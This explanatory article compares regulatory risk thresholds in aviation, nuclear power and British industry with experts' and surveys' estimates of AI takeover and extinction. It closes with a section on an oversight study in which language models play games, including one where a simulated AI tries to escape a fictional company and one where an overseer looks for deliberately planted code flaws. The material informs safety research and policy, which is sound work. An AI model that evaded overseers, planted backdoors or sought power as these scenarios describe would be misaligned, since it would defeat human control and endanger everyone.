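# Acceptable-risk thresholds in hazardous fields compared with estimates of AI takeover

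## What a risk threshold is and how risk figures are stated

A risk threshold is a stated level of probability, or of probability and harm together, above which a regulator or company does not accept an activity. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have used such thresholds for decades. More recently, people who study advanced artificial intelligence have begun to compare them with estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. In a takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive.

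Acceptable-risk thresholds and estimates of AI takeover are very far apart. Evan Hubinger leads the AI company Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than ten percent, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, so anyone who gives extinction a ten percent chance must consider takeover at least as likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a limit from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

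These fractions differ by a factor of a hundred million. That ratio means very little, because the fractions refer to different events and time periods, and people arrived at them in different ways.

### The event, the unit and the status of the number

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defined a risk in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) as the probability that a specified undesirable event will occur, either in a specified period or as the result of a specified situation. A figure such as "one in ten thousand" is therefore incomplete without the event and the period or situation it refers to.

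In nuclear power, the threshold depends on the event it covers. The American regulator uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The figures differ because a core can melt without releasing much radioactive material. At Three Mile Island in 1979 the core suffered major damage, but the plant contained most of the radioactivity, and the original estimate of long-term deaths was one. For deaths, *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives an upper target of 1 in 10,000 a year for the death of a given person off the site and 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill a hundred people or more.

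The aviation figure belongs near the start of such a chain. It applies to one failure condition, meaning one of the many ways an aircraft's systems can go wrong. Hubinger's estimate belongs at the end, because it covers every route by which AI might kill everyone and counts only that final outcome.

Units cause at least as much confusion. HSE's tables put the risk of death from both solo rock climbing and surgical anaesthesia at 1 in 25,000, but the climbing figure is per hour and the anaesthesia figure is per case. A patient may have two or three operations in a lifetime, while someone who climbs for five hours every weekend climbs for 260 hours a year. The climber's yearly risk is therefore about 1 in 100, which matches HSE's own figure. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 125 over an eighty-year lifetime.

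In aviation, a risk stated "per flight hour" is an average. Under current Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, the analyst normally divides the probability that a failure occurs on a flight of average length by that length. For example, a fault that can occur only at touchdown, with a chance of five in a billion on a five-hour flight, counts as one in a billion per flight hour, even though it poses no danger for almost the whole flight.

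Risk figures also differ in where they come from, and HSE noted these differences when it listed the yearly chances of major events in Britain. The figure for fires that kill ten or more people, about one a year, came from experience. The chance of a tidal surge too large for the Thames Barrier, 1 in 1,000 a year, was a design specification that London's council chose and engineers built to. The chance of an accident causing over 1,500 deaths or serious injuries at the Canvey Island industrial complex, on the Thames, was 1 in 5,000 a year, a deliberately pessimistic expert estimate. HSE warned that some of its figures might overstate the danger by a factor of up to ten.

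Design targets, legal limits and measured rates can differ widely even for the same hazard. The highest yearly risk of death that HSE regards as tolerable for workers is 1 in 1,000. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE's 2001 policy statement, reports recorded rates for 1999/2000 of 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector. Comparing AI risk with the limit therefore means comparing it with the most HSE would tolerate, which is about 21 times the construction rate. Design targets can instead understate the actual risk, because a predicted failure rate leaves out whatever the analyst failed to think of. For this reason, the FAA wants numerical analysis to complement engineering judgement, not replace it. A regulator's figure is also not always legally binding. Among ONR's upper targets, only those that come from the radiation regulations are legal limits, and the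 rest are guidance for its inspectors.

Hubinger's figure is none of these. It is a personal belief, and he offered it as one ("I personally think"). Nobody can check it against a record of past cases, because for loss of control over AI there is no relevant historical record, a difficulty that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Yet figures of all these kinds turn up side by side in the same arguments:

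| Figure | Event | Unit | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | One failure condition that prevents safe flight and landing | Flight hour | Design target | Koessler and colleagues |
| 1 in 10,000 | Severe damage to a reactor's core | Reactor-year | Regulator's threshold | Behrens and Özcan |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more | Year | Guidance for inspectors | ONR |
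| 1 in 1,000 | Tidal surge too large for the Thames Barrier | Year | Design specification | HSE |
| 1 in 21,438 | Death of a construction worker | Year | Measured rate | HSE |
| More than 1 in 10 | Death of all humans through AI | Decade | Personal belief | Stanciuc |

### Individual risk, societal risk and expected deaths

Regulators ask about deaths in two ways. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular person. That person is usually hypothetical: ONR may imagine somebody who lives on the boundary of a nuclear site and whose habits bring the highest exposure to radiation. Societal risk is the yearly chance that one event kills a given number of people or more. (HSE sometimes uses the term more broadly, for the whole range of harm to society, including land that nobody can use afterwards.)

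Individual risk does not depend on how many people share the danger. Suppose a factory exposes a hundred neighbours to a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 each, and some other hazard has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing all eight billion people alive. Individual risk is the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk alone would not distinguish between them. But the number of expected deaths, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, is one hundredth of a death a year around the factory and 800,000 a year for the other hazard.

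A figure for expected deaths doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years both average one death a year, though few people regard them as the same thing. To show the difference, analysts draw a chart with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N or more on the vertical axis. Each hazard appears as a curve. An F-N line is a limit drawn on this chart, showing the highest frequency that the regulator tolerates for each value of N.

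HSE sets one point on such a line for major industrial sites. It treats an accident that kills fifty or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion is as much political as technical in origin. HSE had studied the dangers to people living around Canvey Island, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE then generalised from that judgement, but cautioned that it might not hold for very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. At exactly fifty deaths, the limit amounts to one hundredth of an expected death a year. ONR's upper target for a hundred deaths amounts to one thousandth, so on this measure British regulators are ten times stricter with a nuclear site than with a chemical works.

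### Intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

A regulator can divide risks into bands instead of drawing a single line between safe and unsafe. HSE uses three. Risks in the top band are intolerable, and HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. They are comparable to risks that people treat as trivial in daily life, and inspectors do not usually ask for further action to reduce them. Risks in the wide middle band are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

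The top band begins at an individual risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. The bottom band covers risks below 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines to be read with common sense. It says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most British industries keep risks well below them and public concern usually prompts action first.

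"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". In HSE's usage, tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. ALARP makes that last condition a legal duty, which applies in every band, including the lowest. Under a test set by an English court in 1949, the operator must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. ONR has no formula for "gross", but its starting point is evidence given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, which suggested a factor of ten where risks are high. At that factor, an operator would have to spend up to £10 million on a measure that averts £1 million worth of harm.

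Benefits therefore count in the middle of the scheme but generally not at the top. HSE also holds that society finds some risks unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. The scheme remains current. In 2025 HSE was moving it to new web pages and did not intend to change the principles, although it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors.

Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards. A company might tighten its security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Such a rule includes no probability of harm, so it can't be compared with a figure such as 1 in 10,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds sounder in principle but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They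 recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

### Converting ten percent in a decade

Estimates of AI risk often cover a decade or more, while most industrial limits are yearly. If the danger is constant, the conversion is simple. Let *p* be the chance of the event in any one year. The chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself ten times, and this must equal 0.9:

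(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

Ten percent over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, or 1 in 95. The annual figure is slightly more than one percent because the risk in each later year applies only if the world has survived the earlier ones. Since everyone would die together, this is also each person's individual risk, about 105 times HSE's upper limit for members of the public. HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so a risk of this size would roughly double it.

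The same rate is about 1.2 in a million per hour, which is 1,200 times the aviation figure. Most of the original factor of a hundred million came from comparing a risk per decade with a risk per hour. The remaining gap is still large, and it is between the risk to the whole world in an hour and the risk to one aircraft in an hour of flight.

All this assumes that the danger is constant from year to year, as it roughly is for a reactor in steady operation. The danger of AI takeover may instead be concentrated at the moment when a developer first runs a system able to take over. If that happens in the seventh year of a ten-year period, the chance of catastrophe is zero for six years, ten percent in the seventh, and zero for the remaining three if the system turns out to be safe. A regulator who checked the yearly figure would have approved the activity in each of the first six years. Anyone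 could also lower the yearly figure by averaging over a longer period, since the same ten percent over a century is only about 0.1 percent a year. A forecaster who does not know when the system will first run may still quote one percent a year, but that constant rate reflects uncertainty about the timing rather than a constant hazard.

The effect of a delay depends on how the risk is spread over time. If the rate is constant, a one-year halt removes about one percentage point of risk. If all the risk falls at one moment, a halt only postpones the ten percent, unless people use the time to make the system safer. Risk concentrated in this way is better stated per case, as HSE does for anaesthesia, which here means ten percent for the first system able to take over. Aviation, nuclear and industrial limits are stated per hour or per year, and averaging the ten percent to match them hides the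 moment when somebody has to decide.

People who accept this arithmetic still draw four different conclusions from the contrast between existing risk limits and takeover estimates. Some conclude that AI development is unacceptable, because no regulator would license a reactor or an aircraft at odds anywhere near these. Others think even the limits for reactors and aircraft are too loose for AI, since regulators wrote them for accidents that leave most of humanity alive. A third group thinks the two kinds of number cannot be compared, because engineers derive theirs largely from the failure rates of known parts, whereas a takeover estimate is a judgement about something that has never happened. A fourth group rejects any fixed limit, because they think the tolerable level of risk depends on what AI would bring and what would happen without it.

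## Estimates of AI takeover and extinction

Published estimates of the danger from advanced AI range from less than 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. People often call such a figure "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", but some use "doom" to mean extinction, others takeover, and others any civilisation-scale disaster. The estimates also differ in the period they cover and the conditions they assume, as Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* notes.

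### Estimates by individuals

Hubinger gave his estimate in response to Jacob Coxon, who announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger reposted the message, agreed with Coxon and put the chance at more than ten percent within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

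Coxon was talking about the period to about 2030 and gave no probability, while Hubinger was talking about the period to 2036. Someone can agree that AI could kill everyone by 2030 without giving that a ten percent chance. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, and criticised him for offering no proof and no specific examples that regulators could act on. The post is therefore evidence of what people in the industry believe, but adds little about their reasons.

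*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. His range overlaps with Hubinger's figure, but it covers a much broader set of outcomes. A war or an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would fit Amodei's description, even if AI systems never took control.

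Lists of estimates usually leave out details such as which outcome a figure refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which relies on Wikipedia, gives it as 50 percent. For Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 46 percent, but AI Impacts' article *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* (2023) gives 10 to 20 percent for extinction. A person can consistently give both figures in answer to different questions, but readers can't tell from the lists whether that happened. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, is listed at 10 to 30 percent, also without a stated outcome. The same list has no figure for Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, or for OpenAI's Sam Altman, although Altman has called superintelligence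 "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

At the high end, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that a powerful AI built with current techniques would be "roughly certain to kill everybody". He and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their near-certainty is conditional on somebody building such a system, so the overall chance of extinction is lower, by an amount that depends on how likely people are to stop first. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) thought the book better than he had expected but remained too uncertain to argue for any position. He also remarked that in some circles a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme view.

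Informed sceptics give estimates of about one percent or less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01 percent. According to AI Impacts, two researchers who describe themselves as AI optimists put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly one percent. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists Fodor's estimate of 0.0005 percent, or 1 in 200,000, for extinction by 2120. The other two estimates have no end date.

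| Who | Date | Outcome | Period and condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2023 | Everyone killed | No period; if built with current techniques | "Roughly certain" | AI Impacts |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2025 list | Extinction after loss of control | None given | 50% | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2025 list | "Doom", undefined | None given | 10–20% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
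| Elon Musk | 2025 list | "Doom", undefined | None given | 10–30% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dario Amodei | Quoted in 2025 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given | 10–25% | *An International Agreement* |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | All humans killed | Ten years; no condition | More than 10% | Forlini |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Extinction | None given | 10–20% | AI Impacts |
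| Two "AI optimists" | 2023 | Catastrophic takeover | None given | About 1% | AI Impacts |
| Yann LeCun | 2025 list | "Doom", undefined | None given | Less than 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Fodor | Listed after 2022 | Extinction | By 2120; no condition | 0.0005% | Hadshar |

### Surveys of AI researchers

People who volunteer an estimate may be unusually worried or unusually dismissive. A survey reduces that problem by asking a whole profession the same question. The most cited survey dates from autumn 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon", but researchers were still using the 2023 answers as their benchmark in November 2026.

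For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 percent. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question covers extinction and also takeovers that people survive. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

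The other respondents, chosen at random, received one of two similar versions, and the medians were again 5 or 10 percent. Every respondent also got a separate question about how likely "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction would be if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Thirty-eight percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts has a good answer to a related worry, that alarmed researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human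 machines had the same median of 5 percent. This does not answer Dietterich's objection, because the wording of questions can influence people who have no settled opinion, and AI Impacts relies on those people's answers here.

Selection can strongly affect the results in other samples. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap from the earlier result partly to who chose to attend, and partly to AI progress since then and to new wording that asked about AI development continuing "unimpeded".

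In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than among researchers. Kauk does not treat these answers as new, independent opinions, because the models probably reproduce an average of what people have written. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18 percent of the models' explanations.

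### Forecasting panels

The newest expert estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly and which began with 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026, respondents estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimates are 1, 5 and 10 percent for the same years.

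The panel also considered much smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term predictions, gave 70 percent.

The order is reversed for extinction. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The median AI expert put extinction through AI by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Because nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded the forecasters who best predicted the other participants' answers. The best scorers tended to give lower risks. But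 superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another, which may show only that they know one another's views. They had also been worse at foreseeing progress in AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* reports that they had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to advances that then took place, while the experts had given 24.6 percent.

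A later project published in 2024 by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who already disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

| Group | Date | Outcome | Period and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
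| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% |
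| Expert panel | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

Two estimates of ten percent can refer to very different outcomes. In a study that the University of Queensland (2026) publicised in June, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have more than a ten percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody acts to reduce the danger. The study counts any of these as catastrophic: losses of more than $100 billion, a million deaths or a global collapse of democracy. With practical safeguards, the experts put only 5 of the risks above ten percent.

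### Risk under different safety plans

The estimates of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, depend even more on how much effort people put into safety. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sets out five plans in descending order of political support and estimates the chance of AI takeover.

Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years of slow, controlled development with heavy spending on safety. Greenblatt still puts the risk of takeover at 7 percent. In Plan B the American government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. In Plan C the leading company is only two to nine months ahead of its rivals, and it uses that time for safety work. In Plan D the company's leaders give little support, and a small internal team works on safety with limited computing power. In Plan E almost nobody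 makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75 percent. His estimates for the other plans fall between 7 and 75 percent.

Plans C and D are minimal safety plans for situations with little time, money or political support, and they leave a large risk in place. Greenblatt thinks people should concentrate on advancing them. This is a judgement about where effort will help most, and someone can hold it and still consider the remaining risk intolerable.

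In 2026 Greenblatt and others published a fuller version of Plan A, under which the United States and China would slow AI development together until about 2040. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the responses. Greenblatt wrote that the plan "isn't likely to happen", so his 7 percent estimate applies to a scenario he considers unlikely. Soares praised the plan but doubted that it would work as written. He thinks that humans working with AI on the problem would probably converge on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He thinks a complete shutdown of development is more likely to work and "has a shot".

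### How much of the spread is disagreement

The same groups in the tournament answered several versions of the question, so the effect of the question can be separated from the effect of who answered it. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. For the superforecasters, it was between a sixth and a fifth.

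Changing the assumed conditions changes the estimates by a similar amount. In a follow-up survey, the organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. Greenblatt's figure rises nearly elevenfold from Plan A to Plan E.

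The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar also lists, shows why a probability is higher when it assumes that certain conditions are met. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities for the years to 2070: that it becomes feasible to build advanced AI systems that can plan and pursue goals (65 percent), that people have strong incentives to use them (80 percent), that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (40 percent), and that some of the systems then seek power with very damaging results, such as a trillion dollars of harm (65 percent).

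0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

Assuming that the systems become feasible removes the first factor, which raises the result from about 14 to 21 percent without changing the other estimates.

The period an estimate covers affects it more than any other factor when one of the dates compared is near. The experts' median for extinction was 0.02 percent by 2030 and 3 percent by 2100, which is 150 times as high. For superforecasters the ratio was 3,800. Over longer periods, the choice of period has almost no effect. In the 2023 survey, the mean estimate was 14.4 percent among researchers who considered the next hundred years and 16.2 percent among those given no time limit.

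Much disagreement remains after accounting for these effects. In 2023, researchers who answered an identically worded question gave estimates from 0 to 70 percent, even after Kauk excluded the most extreme tenth. The concerned and sceptical groups in 2024 estimated the probability of the same outcome by the same date, and their figures differed by a factor of about 170. The organisers chose these participants because they disagreed, so the ratio overstates the division among experts generally. But it is larger than the combined effect of changing the outcome and the condition.

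The 2026 panel's median for 2050, assuming rapid progress, was 5 percent, less than half of Hubinger's figure. The panel's question covers a longer period and a much broader outcome than his, and it assumes the more dangerous of the two scenarios. Since all three differences should make the panel's figure higher than his, Hubinger and the median expert must disagree about the danger itself.

The two groups' estimates fall on either side of HSE's upper limit for members of the public. Averaged over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction is about a 1 in 20,500 annual risk of death for each person alive, roughly half the limit. The AI experts' 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the limit.

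## The view that AI development breaches other fields' safety standards

HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to the risk to one member of the public. Some critics of AI companies instead use the limits that nuclear and aviation regulators set for whole accidents, and conclude that no regulator would let another industry take the risks these companies are taking. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark have argued this most fully. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology.

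### Russell's argument

Russell gave his figures to The Times in December 2025, in Damian Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. His argument has three steps:

1. An acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year.
2. An acceptable chance of extinction must be lower than that, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.
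3. AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

The second step makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. Russell's factor is lenient toward the AI companies, because a factor based on the number of deaths would be much larger. A meltdown may kill hardly anyone, and extinction would kill eight billion people.

The third step requires an estimate of the risk from AI, which Russell does not state. Both ends of his range imply the same one:

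100,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000 a year

Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk about ten times as high, which would make AI between one million and ten million times too dangerous. Whitworth also lists AI company heads' estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm, including 10 percent from Pichai, but gives no time period, so they can't be converted into yearly rates.

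Russell's starting point is less secure because his figure for reactors varies. On 2 December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade eight AI companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes a statement in which Russell asked for proof that the companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". In The Times he had given 1 in 10 million for reactors and 1 in 100 million for extinction. The statement also applies the limit to loss of control, which people might survive, rather than to extinction. Tegmark gives a third figure for reactors. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from late 2025 hosted by Liron Shapira, he said that a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000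 years.

Tegmark's figure is a thousand times looser than the one Russell gave The Times, and checking which is closer to the actual standard requires the regulators' own documents. If Russell had started from 1 in 10,000 and kept his other steps, his limit for extinction would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. AI would then be 100 to 1,000 times too dangerous, which still supports his conclusion, though by a less striking multiple.

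Russell told Whitworth that he sees a "long, narrow, difficult" path to safe superintelligence and that companies are not following it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares "see no way" to build it. His limit is therefore a condition that developers must prove they meet before going ahead. In his statement for the index, he complained that companies admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers".

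Russell wants governments to set the limits because he thinks companies can't hold back alone. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm", but that investors would remove anyone who did so unilaterally. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with every human life (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). At another event in the city, he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence" (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Under that approach, a cyberattack that kills thousands would have one limit and extinction a far stricter one, much as nuclear regulators distinguish between a damaged core and a large release of radiation.

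### Why Tegmark wants approval in advance

Tegmark compares AI with medicines, cars and restaurants, whose makers or owners must meet safety standards before selling anything. In July 2026 he told Democracy Now!, in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, that an American health inspector could close a sandwich shop over rats in the kitchen but could not stop the owner from releasing a superintelligence instead.

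Tegmark wants to require approval in advance because some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them. People introduced seatbelts and speed limits after others had died in cars. He thinks this was a good way to regulate cars but would be a bad way to regulate hydrogen bombs. He puts superintelligence in the same category as hydrogen bombs, and most other AI, including software that predicts protein shapes, in the same category as cars.

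Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, answered in the debate that aviation regulators ask for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could write such statements for a system as general as a frontier AI model. He also feared that a licensing body would end up blocking useful models for other reasons, such as the jobs they might displace.

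Tegmark replied that working out the evidence is the company's job. He would be content to begin by requiring only a good quantitative case that a new system will not overthrow the American government. Ball's point about parts is serious because it means that AI developers may have no way to show that they meet a numerical limit. Tegmark and Russell would treat that as a reason to withhold permission, while Ball treats it as a reason to regulate AI mainly after harms appear, as governments have done with computers and software.

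### The Compton constant and the oversight games

Tegmark also tried to calculate the risk in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), written with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. The paper starts from other industries' numerical standards, which it gives as fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 for reactors. The aircraft figure is far looser than the design limit of one in a billion. AI developers had nothing similar for one of their main ideas for controlling superintelligence, which is to have weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones.

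The "Compton constant" is the paper's term for the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have approved the first atomic test only after calculations put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at a few in a million.

To study supervision, Engels and colleagues had about fifteen language models play four games against one another. In each game one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. The researchers then gave every model an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use, for each role in each game. If the evader's rating is higher than the overseer's by some gap, the overseer's chance of winning is:

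1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

At a gap of zero the chance is 50 percent, and at 400 points it is about 9 percent. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They modelled performance in a game as staying flat while models are too weak to play, then rising steadily with ability, and levelling off once a model cannot play any better.

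They could use these curves to estimate how well a chain of supervision would work, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Each added link narrows the gap that any one supervisor faces but creates another chance of failure. Suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage in a game against opponents of equal general ability, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. If the target is 400 points more able than the first overseer, a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time, so the chain helps. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56 percent. Without the initial advantage, one step is always best.

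For each game the researchers calculated the best possible chain for a target 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

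Debate appears to have by far the best results, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success in the games generally falls towards zero when the gap exceeds about 1,000 points.

When Shapira asked Tegmark for his own estimate, Tegmark cited this work and said that control fails 92 percent of the time "in our most optimistic scenario". The published rates don't support that description. At a gap of 400 points, control fails 48.3 percent of the time in Debate and between 86.5 and 90.6 percent in the other games. A wider gap would give higher failure rates, but that would be a more pessimistic scenario.

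Tegmark then put the chance of losing control at "definitely over 90%" if companies can legally launch a superintelligence without meeting any safety standard. He doesn't expect this to be allowed, because he thinks neither the Chinese nor the American government will tolerate a technology that could overthrow it, and he described himself as "quite optimistic". His estimate therefore can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10 percent, which has no such condition.

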